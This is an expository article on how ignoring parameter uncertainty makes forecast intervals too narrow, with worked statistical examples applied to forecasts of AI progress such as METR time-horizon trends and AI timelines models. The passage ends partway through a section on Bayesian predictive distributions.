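# Parameter uncertainty and the coverage of forecast intervals for AI progress

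## Forecast intervals, fitted parameters and coverage

A forecast interval is a range, stated in advance, that should contain a future outcome with a given probability. People who forecast AI progress publish such ranges for quantities such as benchmark scores or the year in which AI systems will do all of a company's coding. Many of these ranges rest on a model with parameters, such as a growth rate, that the forecaster has to estimate from limited data. Parameter uncertainty is the remaining doubt about the true values of those parameters. If the forecaster treats the estimates as exact, the range will be too narrow, and outcomes will fall outside it more often than the stated probability implies. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice.

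### A small example

In a hypothetical example, a quantity roughly doubles every year. Measured in doublings since some starting value, it stands at 1.2, 1.8, 3.0, 4.0, 4.8 and 6.2 in years one to six. The least-squares line (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points) rises by 1.0 doubling a year, and the points scatter around it with an estimated standard deviation of 0.2. Extended to year ten, the line gives 10.0 doublings.

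A quick way to calculate a 90% interval around that 10.0 is to take the line and the scatter as given. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval is 10.0 ± 0.33, or 9.67 to 10.33. This is called a plug-in interval because the forecaster puts estimates into a formula in place of the true values. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021) also call this the "naive" method in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*.

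Six data points do not determine a line very precisely. A 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 0.90 to 1.10 doublings a year. A confidence interval is a range for a fitted quantity, such as a slope, not for a future observation. An error of 0.1 in the slope is hard to see in the six data points. But the fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, at year 3.5, so by year ten the same error moves the forecast by 0.65 doublings, about twice the half-width of the plug-in interval.

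The textbook remedy for a straight line is short. In the notation of course notes from McGill University, slightly simplified, the two ranges at a new point are

$$\text{confidence interval: } \hat{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{h} \qquad\qquad \text{forecast interval: } \hat{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+h}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the height of the line and $s$ is the estimated scatter. The 1 under the second root stands for the new observation's scatter, and $h$ stands for the error in the line. With one predictor, $h = 1/n + (x-\bar{x})^2/\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2$, which grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. The multiplier $t$ replaces 1.645 because the scatter is also estimated; for six points it is 2.13. In year ten $h$ is 2.58, so the error in the line contributes more than twice as much variance as the scatter.

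| 90% range for year ten | Limits, in doublings | Allows for scatter | Allows for error in the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in interval | 9.67 to 10.33 | yes | no |
| Confidence interval for the line's height | 9.31 to 10.69 | no | yes |
| Forecast interval with both | 9.19 to 10.81 | yes | yes |

The 90% is the nominal level, the probability the forecaster attaches to the interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and undercoverage is coverage below the nominal level. Tian and colleagues define the coverage probability by averaging over both the past data and the future outcome. It therefore describes a method over many uses, since a single interval either contains its outcome or misses it.

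If the true process in the example is a straight line with normal scatter, the coverage of the plug-in method can be calculated exactly. The standard error of the forecast is 0.2 × √3.58, or 0.38, and the forecast error divided by it follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The plug-in limits lie only 0.87 standard errors from the centre, so the "90%" interval contains the outcome about 57% of the time. The shortfall arises only because the forecaster treated estimates as exact values. Coverage rises to about 70% if the forecast is one year ahead instead of four, and to about 88% if it is still four years ahead but uses sixty yearly points instead of six. Most of the disagreement over parameter uncertainty is about which of these cases a real forecast resembles.

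Statisticians mostly call a forecast interval a "prediction interval", and some call it a "confidence interval". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, objected to "confidence interval" because a future value is a random quantity, while a parameter is fixed but unknown. The lead time is the time between the date of the forecast and the date of the outcome.

### Where forecast errors come from

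In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of forecast error: random scatter, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the process perfectly; the parameter estimates; the choice of model, since another curve might have described the past as well or better; and uncertainty about whether the process that generated the past data will continue.

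A plug-in interval accounts only for scatter. The "forecast interval with both" in the table adds uncertainty in the parameter estimates, but it still assumes that growth is linear on this scale and will remain so.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separated scatter from estimation error algebraically. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's value is last year's plus a steady rate of change plus a random shock. If $\mu$ is the true rate, $\hat{\mu}$ the estimated one and $\tau$ the lead time in years, the forecast error is

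$$\tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \text{the sum of the } \tau \text{ shocks still to come.}$$

These shocks accumulate, unlike scatter around a fixed line, so the forecast gets worse with lead time even when $\mu$ is known. The variance they contribute grows in proportion to $\tau$, while the variance from misestimating the rate grows as $\tau^2/m$, where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. The two are equal when $\tau = m$. With five yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond used in most of their tests, error in the estimated rate contributes as much variance to a forecast five years ahead as all the shocks over those five years.

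Whether published intervals include parameter uncertainty depends largely on the forecaster's software and habits. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), standard regression intervals usually allow for uncertainty in the estimated parameters, while standard time-series intervals typically allow for scatter alone. On Hyndsight, Hyndman compared two functions in the same R forecasting package that could both fit a random walk with drift, only one of which included uncertainty in the drift. He ran both on 50 simulated values and forecast 40 steps ahead. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the interval that includes drift uncertainty should be about 35% wider by the last step.

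Uncertainty about the choice of model is harder to put into a formula. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. An interval computed from any one curve leaves out the differences between them, however carefully the analyst treats the parameters. Past data also can't reveal a change that has not happened yet. Chatfield cites the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf war of 1990, which abruptly altered many economic series.

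Real forecasts are subject to all four sources of uncertainty at once, so it is hard to tell from results how large any one of them is. Hyndman and his co-authors tested exponential smoothing, a common family of time-series methods, on held-out data. The nominal 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of outcomes. Hyndsight attributes the gap to the combined effect of the sources the intervals omit, so the gap does not measure parameter uncertainty alone.

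### Three kinds of AI forecast

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sorts forecasts of advanced AI into model-based and judgment-based. Here the model-based group needs to be split further, because some models take their parameters from data and others largely from their builders' opinions.

Trends fitted to data most closely resemble the small example. The best known comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measured each AI system's time horizon, which is the human working time of the software tasks that it completes with 50% probability. Then they fitted a least-squares line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval is for the doubling time and doesn't directly give a range for the next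 system's time horizon, which also depends on how far individual systems fall from the line.

The points on this graph are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates are not used to estimate a system's time horizon, only to plot the results. The error bars therefore concern the measurement of existing systems. METR (2026) says they often extend a factor of two in both directions, mostly because the set of tasks is small.

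Scaling laws are also fitted trends, relating a model's prediction error to the computing power used in training. An illustration in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows a 90% band that widens as the curve extends past the data. The band is for the mean and assumes that the form of the curve is right. It includes estimation error, which a plug-in interval omits, but leaves out the scatter of a single new training run, which a plug-in interval includes. A reader who treats either one as a full forecast interval will underestimate how often results fall outside it.

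Judgmental forecasts are probabilities or ranges that a person or group states without computing them from a fitted model. Some start from a model's output and adjust it. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved the median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030, the output of the group's own simulation, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. His 10th and 90th percentiles, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), were 2027.5 and 2085. He did not calculate the 2085 figure with a formula, so there was no step at which he could have plugged in an estimated parameter.

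The remaining kind is the underlying simulation. Modellers write equations for how AI research depends on computing power, labour and its own results, choose a range for each parameter, and run the equations many times with values drawn from those ranges. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". Thomas Kwa built a smaller version, with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He described his ranges as basically educated guesses, gathered from other models and from asking around. His range for one parameter, how much more efficient AI must become to automate a further share of research, is 1.5 to 4.2. A colleague would have set the lower end at 2.1.

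Kwa's equations contain no random term. The path is fixed once the program has drawn the parameters, so the entire spread of his results is parameter uncertainty. This is the reverse of a plug-in interval, but coverage may still be poor because the parameter ranges are opinions and can be too narrow or too wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds the outputs of such models highly sensitive to their inputs. Kwa gives an example from the larger model, where a single parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

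A plug-in interval treats parameters estimated from a sample as if they were known, so strictly speaking only a trend fitted to data can yield one. Coverage can be measured for any range that has a nominal level and an outcome to compare it with, however the range was produced. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) measures the coverage of 80% ranges that language models gave for the results of economic studies. For five models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, they contained 65.3%, the only figure that differed from 80% by more than chance would explain.

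The practical obstacle to measuring coverage is getting enough outcomes. A forecaster can test fitted trends with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data available then. Forecasts based on judgment can mostly be tested only after the events they predict. Kwa thought a hindcast of his simulation was probably not feasible, because the simulation mainly describes AI automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025.

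### Three views of how much it matters

One view is that forecasters can usually treat fitted parameters as known. Chatfield held this view for most time-series work because the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage shrinks in proportion as the number of observations grows, and he judged it smaller than several other errors that nobody corrects for. The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* notes that for forecasts one step ahead the extra spread is slight and "often ignored". In AI, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It computes 95% intervals for benchmark scores and finds that their width comes mainly from the intrinsic scatter of the scores and less from estimation error.

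Others, however, hold that the forecaster must include parameter uncertainty in the interval. In *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, Helske and Nyblom (2015) describe it as well known that plug-in intervals for a standard class of time-series models have coverage below the nominal level. The case for including parameter uncertainty is strongest when records are short and lead times are long. Farmer and Lafond often had only 15 or 20 yearly values per technology, and the original METR trend was based on 12 frontier systems. Chatfield himself made an exception for series of fewer than about 50 observations, especially with many parameters and longer lead times, and nearly every trend in AI capabilities falls within that exception.

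The third view is that a wrong or changing model does more damage than misestimated parameters. This view is compatible with either of the others. Chatfield held it together with the first, tolerating plug-in intervals partly because uncertainty about the model's structure is probably larger than uncertainty about its parameters. The small example shows how this could be true. If growth speeds up after year six from 1.0 to 1.2 doublings a year, the expected value in year ten becomes 10.8, which is at the upper limit of the wider interval that allows for both scatter and uncertainty in the fitted line. That interval then contains the outcome only about half the time. The correction for parameter uncertainty is still worth making, since the plug-in interval would contain the outcome far less often, but it isn't designed to account for a change in the growth rate.

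## The view that fitted values can be treated as known

A plug-in interval takes almost no extra work once a forecaster has fitted a model, because its limits are percentiles of the fitted distribution. Researchers who pool several studies of one treatment in a meta-analysis commonly use this kind of interval for the true effect in the next study. The formula is short because it treats the estimated variance between studies as the true variance. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) acknowledges this simplicity but warns that coverage can fall well below the nominal level when there are few studies.

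Chatfield argues that the loss of coverage from treating fitted values as known shrinks as data accumulate, which is true under fairly ordinary conditions. This is a better defence of the practice than convenience, which would be weak on its own.

### Why the shortfall fades

Let $G(y;\theta)$ be the probability that the outcome is at most $y$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ observations. Tian and colleagues define the plug-in upper bound at level $1-\alpha$ as the smallest $y$ for which $G(y;\hat\theta)$ reaches $1-\alpha$. The lower bound uses the same definition with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\alpha$, so a 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution.

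Now let $\kappa(\hat\theta)$ be the true probability that the outcome falls below the upper bound, given a particular estimate. If the estimate is exact, $\kappa$ equals $1-\alpha$. Tian and colleagues expand $\kappa$ around the true parameter value and average over all the data sets that the forecaster might have seen. For a single parameter, this gives

$$\text{coverage} = 1-\alpha + \frac{1}{n}\left(a\,\kappa' + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\kappa''\right) + \text{smaller terms,}$$

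where $a/n$ is the bias of the estimate, $b/n$ is its variance, and $\kappa'$ and $\kappa''$ are the first and second derivatives of $\kappa$ at the true value. The coverage error is therefore of order $1/n$: ten times as much data leaves about a tenth of the error.

The shortfall in coverage shrinks as $1/n$, faster than the typical error in an estimate, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Some shortfall remains because narrowing an interval loses more coverage than widening it by the same amount gains. For example, if the estimated standard deviation is 20% too low, a 95% interval for a normal outcome covers 88.3% of outcomes, and if it is 20% too high, 98.1%. The average is 93.2%, or 1.8 points short. With errors of 10%, the interval covers 92.2% or 96.9%, and the average is only 0.4 points short. Halving the error therefore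 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. Since halving the error takes four times as much data, the shortfall is roughly proportional to $1/n$.

*The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) gives the same order of error when the observations are dependent, for plug-in limits on a value $k$ steps beyond the end of a time series. In *Prediction and asymptotics* (1996), Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox also derived the $1/n$ term and remarked that it may sometimes be so small that "further consideration is unnecessary", but they spent most of the paper on ways to remove the error.

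Smith (1997) offers a different defence in *Predictive Inference, Rare Events and Hierarchical Models*. Forecasters often plug in maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The resulting probability for any future event is then itself a maximum likelihood estimate, "so it may not be all bad". The usual Bayesian method instead averages the forecast over plausible parameter values. For exponentially distributed data and large samples, Smith found that the plug-in method estimated the probability of an extreme value with lower mean squared error than the Bayesian method whenever that probability was below about 18%. But coverage is a different criterion. In the same example, the Bayesian method with a standard prior gives intervals with exactly the right coverage, while Smith accepts that plug-in coverage is typically too low.

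### The next draw from a normal sample

The size of the shortfall is easiest to see with $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution and a forecast of the next draw. The forecaster estimates the mean as $\bar{y}$ and the standard deviation as $s$ (with the usual divisor $n-1$), and the plug-in 95% interval is $\bar{y} \pm 1.96\,s$. Because the mean is estimated, the variance of the forecast error is $1+1/n$ times that of a single draw. As with the fitted line in the small example, Student's t distribution then gives the exact coverage, here with $n-1$ degrees of freedom:

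$$P\left(|t_{n-1}| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right).$$

| Observations ($n$) | Coverage of the "95%" interval | Shortfall, in points | Shortfall × $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 9.8 | 49 |
| 10 | 90.6% | 4.4 | 44 |
| 30 | 93.6% | 1.4 | 41 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 0.4 | 40 |

The last column settles near 40, as the $1/n$ rate implies. Most of the shortfall comes from estimating the standard deviation. If the forecaster knew it and had to estimate only the mean, five observations would give a coverage of 92.6%. The maximum likelihood estimate of the standard deviation lowers coverage further, to about 82% with five observations, because it divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ and so is too low on average.

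An error of 1.4 points is little cause for concern for a forecaster with thirty observations. Even with twelve, the number of frontier systems behind METR's original trend, coverage would be about 91%. That figure assumes the next system is drawn from the same distribution as the others, with no trend to extend.

### An insurance simulation with known parameters

Real forecasts usually have more parameters than this, and no exact formula for coverage. Insurers, for example, routinely forecast how much they still have to pay on accidents that have already happened. In *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, Van Oirbeek and Verdonck (2026) used simulation to measure the shortfall in interval coverage for this forecast. An insurer's payment records, with one row for each accident year, form a triangle because the oldest accidents have several years of payments and the most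 recent have only one.

In the main design, insurers pay claims over five years. The model has an average payment pattern across those years and a concentration parameter, which governs how closely each accident year follows the pattern. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck generated 2,000 triangles of each size from this model. For each triangle, they calculated a 95% interval for the outstanding amount twice, first with parameters estimated from that triangle and then with the true ones. Because the data came from the model and the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the difference in coverage is due to estimation alone and not to a wrong model.

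| Accident years | Coverage, estimated parameters | Coverage, true parameters | Shortfall, in points | Average estimate of the concentration (true value 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81.0% | 94.7% | 13.7 | 92.6 |
| 10 | 88.5% | 94.9% | 6.4 | 65.6 |
| 15 | 91.7% | 95.6% | 3.9 | 57.3 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 94.7% | 2.7 | 55.4 |
| 30 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 2.1 | 53.3 |

Across the whole table the shortfall shrinks somewhat faster than $1/n$, mostly because it is so large for the smallest triangles. The shortfall multiplied by the number of accident years is 96 at seven years, but from ten years upward it stays between 54 and 64, which is close to the $1/n$ pattern. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck attribute the shortfall mainly to bias in the estimated concentration. If the estimate is too high, payments look more regular than they are and the interval is too narrow.

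They conclude that the plug-in method is unusable with seven accident years, noticeably miscalibrated with ten and close to calibrated with twenty to thirty. This also seems a fair summary of the evidence for the first view, though how much data is enough depends on the number of parameters. In a separate comparison with ten accident years, lengthening the payment pattern from five years to ten lowered coverage from about 89% to 82%, because twice as many proportions had to be estimated from the same ten rows.

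These are averages over many data sets, and a forecaster has only one. *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction* (Beran, 1992) showed that coverage given the data in hand usually can't approach the nominal level faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This limit applies to corrected intervals as well as plug-in ones. In the insurance simulation, plug-in coverage varied widely with the data. When Van Oirbeek and Verdonck sorted the ten-year triangles by their estimated concentration, coverage was 96.5% in the group with the lowest estimates and 78.3% in the group with the highest. The plug-in intervals were only about 3% narrower on average than those based on the true parameters, but they lost coverage because they were far too narrow for some triangles, and the extra width for others did not make up for it.

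### Where more data do not help

The $1/n$ result holds for regular prediction problems, a term from *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020). In these problems, the fitted distribution of the outcome gets arbitrarily close to the true one as the estimates improve. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox likewise assumed a large amount of information about the parameters and a target of fixed size, and set aside cases in which the data and the target grow together. Predicting the next draw from a normal sample meets these conditions, but extending a trend further ahead as the record lengthens does not.

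Tian and colleagues proved that more data does not fix the plug-in method's coverage error for a common industrial forecast. Suppose a manufacturer put $n$ units into service at the same time and $r$ have failed. It wants an interval for how many of the remaining $n-r$ will fail in the next year. If each remaining unit has the same probability $p$ of failing in that year, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution. The manufacturer estimates $p$ by fitting a distribution of lifetimes to the failures so far.

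With more units in service, the error in $p$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the manufacturer then multiplies the estimate by a number of surviving units that grows in proportion to $n$, so the error in the expected count grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The chance variation in the count also grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The estimation error therefore never becomes small relative to chance. In the limit of infinitely many units, the coverage of a one-sided plug-in bound is

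$$\Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the normal percentile for the nominal level (1.645 for 95%), and $v$ is the variance from estimating $p$ divided by the variance from chance. This is a simplified form of the integral in the paper. If the two variances are equal, a "95%" bound has a coverage of about 88%, and a "90%" interval made from two such bounds has a coverage of about 76%. A million units would do no better than ten thousand. As $v$ grows, the coverage of each bound falls towards 50%.

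By the same formula, treating the estimated mean as known does much less harm in the normal example. The target there is a single draw, whose variance stays fixed as the sample grows. The variance of the estimated mean shrinks, so its ratio to the variance of the draw goes to zero.

In a worked example from Tian and colleagues, 80 of 10,000 units of a product failed in the first 48 months. The 90% plug-in interval for the number of failures in the following year is 23 to 42. They compared it with a bootstrap interval, which they computed by simulating many data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and averaging the resulting forecasts. The bootstrap interval is 20 to 47, and they proved that this method does reach the nominal level in the limit.

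Their other example, on heat-exchanger tubes in nuclear power plants, has much less information. Eight of 20,000 tubes cracked in the first three years, and the forecast is of how many more will crack over the next seven. The plug-in interval is 138 to 180 tubes. The bootstrap interval is 28 to 4,343, and a second version of the bootstrap gives 23 to 1,890. Tian and colleagues doubt that the upper limits mean much in practice, except as a warning that the uncertainty is huge. A reader who saw only the plug-in interval, which is 42 tubes wide, would miss that uncertainty.

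Forecasters still use plug-in intervals for counts like these. The statistics package JMP offers them for forecasts of product failures, and JMP's *Computations for Plug-In Intervals* (2026) describes them as appropriate for forecasting "assuming that the parameter estimate is accurate". Clinical trials raise the same problem, because the timing of an analysis often depends on how many enrolled patients will relapse or die by a given date. Ratti, Perlino and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, knew of only two earlier methods for calculating an interval for that number, both plug-in methods.

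## The view that parameter uncertainty must be carried into the interval

Extending a growth trend is more like predicting the failure counts than predicting the next draw from a normal sample. The forecaster multiplies a small error in the growth rate by the lead time, just as the manufacturer multiplied a small error in an estimated probability by the number of surviving units. If the natural logarithm of a quantity grows by 0.03 a year more than estimated, the outcome will be about 3% above the forecast after one year and 35% above it after ten.

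This multiplication is the main reason to include parameter uncertainty in the interval. More data still make the estimated rate more precise, as Chatfield's argument assumes. But for a random walk with drift, the coverage of a plug-in interval depends largely on how the lead time compares with the length of the record, so a long record does little to improve coverage when the forecast looks equally far ahead.

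### From an error in the rate to an error in the forecast

Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, worked out how fast forecast errors grow in two standard trend models when the forecaster has to estimate the parameters. Farmer and Lafond extended his result for the random walk with drift to the case where the size of the shocks is also estimated, and tested it on 53 technologies. Their research group still works on such models. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of that work, and a new programme at INET Oxford will study how quickly AI capabilities improve.

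Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the quantity in year $t$, and let the yearly shocks around the true rate $\mu$ be independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. The forecaster estimates $\mu$ by averaging the last $m$ changes:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t}(y_i - y_{i-1}) = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

The estimated rate depends only on the first and last points, because the values between them cancel. The estimate is an average of $m$ independent changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$.

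As before, the error in a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is $\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)$ plus the $\tau$ shocks still to come. Multiplying a random quantity by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$, which makes the variance of the first part $K^2\tau^2/m$. The second part is a sum of $\tau$ independent shocks and has variance $K^2\tau$. One part depends only on past shocks and the other only on future shocks, so the variances add:

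$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

In practice the forecaster doesn't know $K$ either, and uses the standard deviation $\hat K$ of the same $m$ changes. For normal shocks, $\hat K$ is independent of the forecast error. Dividing a normal error by an independent estimate of its standard deviation gives Student's t distribution, here with $m-1$ degrees of freedom:

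$$\frac{\text{forecast error}}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}} \sim t_{m-1}.$$

For $m$ past changes, where $m$ is greater than three, and a lead time of $\tau$, Farmer and Lafond give the expected squared error in units of $\hat K^2$ as $\frac{m-1}{m-3}(\tau+\tau^2/m)$. Sampson's version lacks the factor $\frac{m-1}{m-3}$ because he worked with the true variance. With five past changes and a lead time of five years, the expression equals 20, while a forecaster who treated both estimates as exact would expect 5. Error in the estimated rate doubles the expected squared error, and error in the estimated size of the shocks doubles it again.

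### How far coverage falls

The plug-in interval for this model is easy to calculate. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, teaches students to find the standard error of a one-step forecast and multiply it by the square root of the number of steps: "Everything else is determined from this one number". A 95% interval is therefore the point forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\hat K\sqrt{\tau}$.

The true standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\tau/m}$. If the forecaster happens to know $K$ and has to estimate only the rate, the coverage is

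$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+\tau/m}}\right)-1.$$

This is the two-sided form of the formula for the failure counts, with $\tau/m$ in place of $v$. If $K$ is also estimated, the t distribution replaces the normal. The table gives both results for a forecaster with ten past changes, and the last column shows how much wider the interval must be for exactly 95% coverage.

| Lead time, in years | $\tau/m$ | Coverage of the "95%" plug-in interval, $K$ known | Coverage, $K$ estimated | Width needed, relative to plug-in |
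|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 89.0% | 85.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 83.4% | 80.1% | 1.63 |
| 20 | 2 | 74.2% | 71.3% | 2.00 |
| 40 | 4 | 61.9% | 59.6% | 2.58 |

In the column for known $K$, coverage depends only on the ratio of lead time to record length. It is 83% for a forecast ten years ahead from ten yearly changes, and also for one a hundred years ahead from a hundred. When $K$ is estimated and there are only five changes, coverage is 85% one year ahead, 76% at five years and 68% at ten.

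Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows the effect on a longer record, with 33 yearly price changes up to 2013. The logarithm of the price fell by about 0.10 a year on average, and $\hat K$ was 0.15. A plug-in calculation puts the probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at 0.3%. Adding the error in the estimated rate raises this to 1.3%. Farmer and Lafond gave roughly 5%, because they also allowed for successive price changes tending to go in the same direction, which makes both the accumulated shocks and the estimated rate more variable. Parameter uncertainty and the change in the assumed form of the shocks therefore each multiplied the probability by about four.

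### The same calculation for a straight line

The example of six yearly points used a different model, in which each shock affects only one observation. In that model, the forecast error has variance $\sigma^2(1+h)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scatter and $h = 1/n + (x-\bar{x})^2/\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2$ accounts for the error in the fitted line.

If a forecaster fits a line to ten yearly points, numbered 1 to 10, and forecasts five years ahead, the forecast date is 9.5 years from the mean date of 5.5. The squared distances of the ten dates from their mean add up to 82.5. The factor $1+h$ is then $1 + 0.1 + 9.5^2/82.5$, or about 2.19, so the true standard error is 1.48 times the scatter. The plug-in interval uses the scatter alone, so its coverage under the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom is about 78% instead of 95%. Coverage would still be only 81% if the forecaster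 knew $\sigma$, so most of the shortfall comes from error in the fitted line.

Plug-in intervals around a fitted trend have the same width at every lead time. In *STAT 520*, Hitchcock forecasts the average temperature in Dubuque in June 1976. The fitted seasonal curve gives 68.3 degrees, and the standard deviation around it is 3.7, so the 95% interval is 68.3 plus or minus 1.96 × 3.7. On the next slide, he warns that the method would be correct only if the trend's parameters "were known exactly".

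A forecaster who assumed a random walk would have nine yearly changes from the same ten points. If that assumption were true, a plug-in interval five years ahead would have coverage of about 85%, compared with 78% for the line. The coverage is higher because the random walk's plug-in interval already widens with the square root of the lead time, so leaving out the error in the rate removes a smaller part of the total uncertainty.

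### Why the two models disagree about growing uncertainty

When the parameters are known, the error variance of the random walk grows in proportion to the lead time, while that of the straight line stays constant. Sampson found that when the parameters have to be estimated, the variance in both models eventually grows with the square of the lead time.

The models still differ in how quickly more data help. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, approximate the straight-line variance for a forecast $\tau$ steps past the end of $n$ observations as

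$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{4}{n}+\frac{12\tau}{n^2}+\frac{12\tau^2}{n^3}\right).$$

Doubling the length of the record divides the $\tau^2$ term by eight for a linear trend but only halves it for a random walk. Every point helps to estimate the slope of a line, and points further apart in time help more. In a random walk, only the two end points help to estimate the drift, and the difference between them includes the accumulated shocks as well as the drift.

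Estimation error therefore becomes important at shorter lead times for a straight line than for a random walk when the record is short, but at longer lead times when the record is long. With ten points, it contributes as much variance as the scatter at a lead time of about four years for the straight line and nine years for the random walk. With thirty points, the lead times are about 32 and 29 years.

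Clements and Hendry also limit Sampson's finding. The two variances grow at the same rate only if the record stays fixed while the lead time grows indefinitely. If the record lengthens too, however slowly, the variance of the random walk eventually far exceeds that of the line.

Parameter uncertainty complicates one common argument for preferring the random walk. According to course notes from SMU, most economists believe that economic series follow random trends because they think straight-line intervals are too optimistic, especially at long lead times. Outcomes do fall outside these intervals too often if the trend is random. But even if the straight line were exactly right, outcomes would fall outside plug-in intervals too often, and increasingly so at longer lead times, because they ignore estimation error. The misses can help distinguish the two models only if the intervals include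 that error.

The choice matters because each formula is correct only when its own model generated the data. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations that grew by 2.5% a period and fitted both models to each series. When the data came from a random walk and they fitted a line, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.043 percentage points for the growth rate. The estimates varied about twelve times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.51 points. When the data came from a line and they fitted a random walk, the formula gave 0.71 points, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.07.

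The same mistake makes the interval much too narrow in the case of ten points and five years. If the data follow a random walk, the error variance of the line's forecast averages about 5.4 times what the straight-line formula gives, even though the formula includes estimation error. Little of this gap comes from a worse point forecast, since its expected squared error is only about 20% higher than with the right model.

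Clements and Hendry found something similar in British national income from 1870 to 1993, where the trend line's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. It is rarely possible to tell from a short record which model is right. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for the standard tests, and chose the random walk partly because it forecast better, especially at short lead times.

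### Three ways to correct the interval

The simplest correction uses the t distribution directly. For the random walk with drift, the 95% interval is

$$y_t+\tau\hat\mu \;\pm\; t_{m-1}\,\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For a straight line, the exact interval is the textbook one from the small example. The idea is old: Tian and colleagues trace it to R. A. Fisher, who derived such an interval in 1935 for the next observation from a normal sample. In 1975 David Cox described the general principle, which is to find a quantity that combines the data and the outcome and whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters. The forecast error divided by its estimated standard error is one.

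Including parameter uncertainty widens the interval. With five past changes and a lead time of five years, the exact interval is twice as wide as the plug-in interval on the logarithmic scale. The difference looks larger on the original scale. If $\hat K$ is 0.15, the plug-in interval runs from 0.52 to 1.9 times the central forecast, and the exact interval runs from 0.27 to 3.7 times. A planner may find the exact interval of little use, but the plug-in interval would contain the outcome only 76% of the time.

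The exact interval also requires normal, independent shocks and a model simple enough to derive the interval algebraically. According to freerangestats.info, all but the most trivial methods lack a simple way to calculate the uncertainty from estimated parameters, let alone from choices such as how many past values to include. The random walk with drift is one of the exceptions, and R Documentation's *rwf* describes a command for it.

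Forecasters with more complicated models can use a Bayesian predictive distribution instead. They start with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believe about the parameters before seeing the data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The forecast is then an average over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid\text{data})=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta.$$

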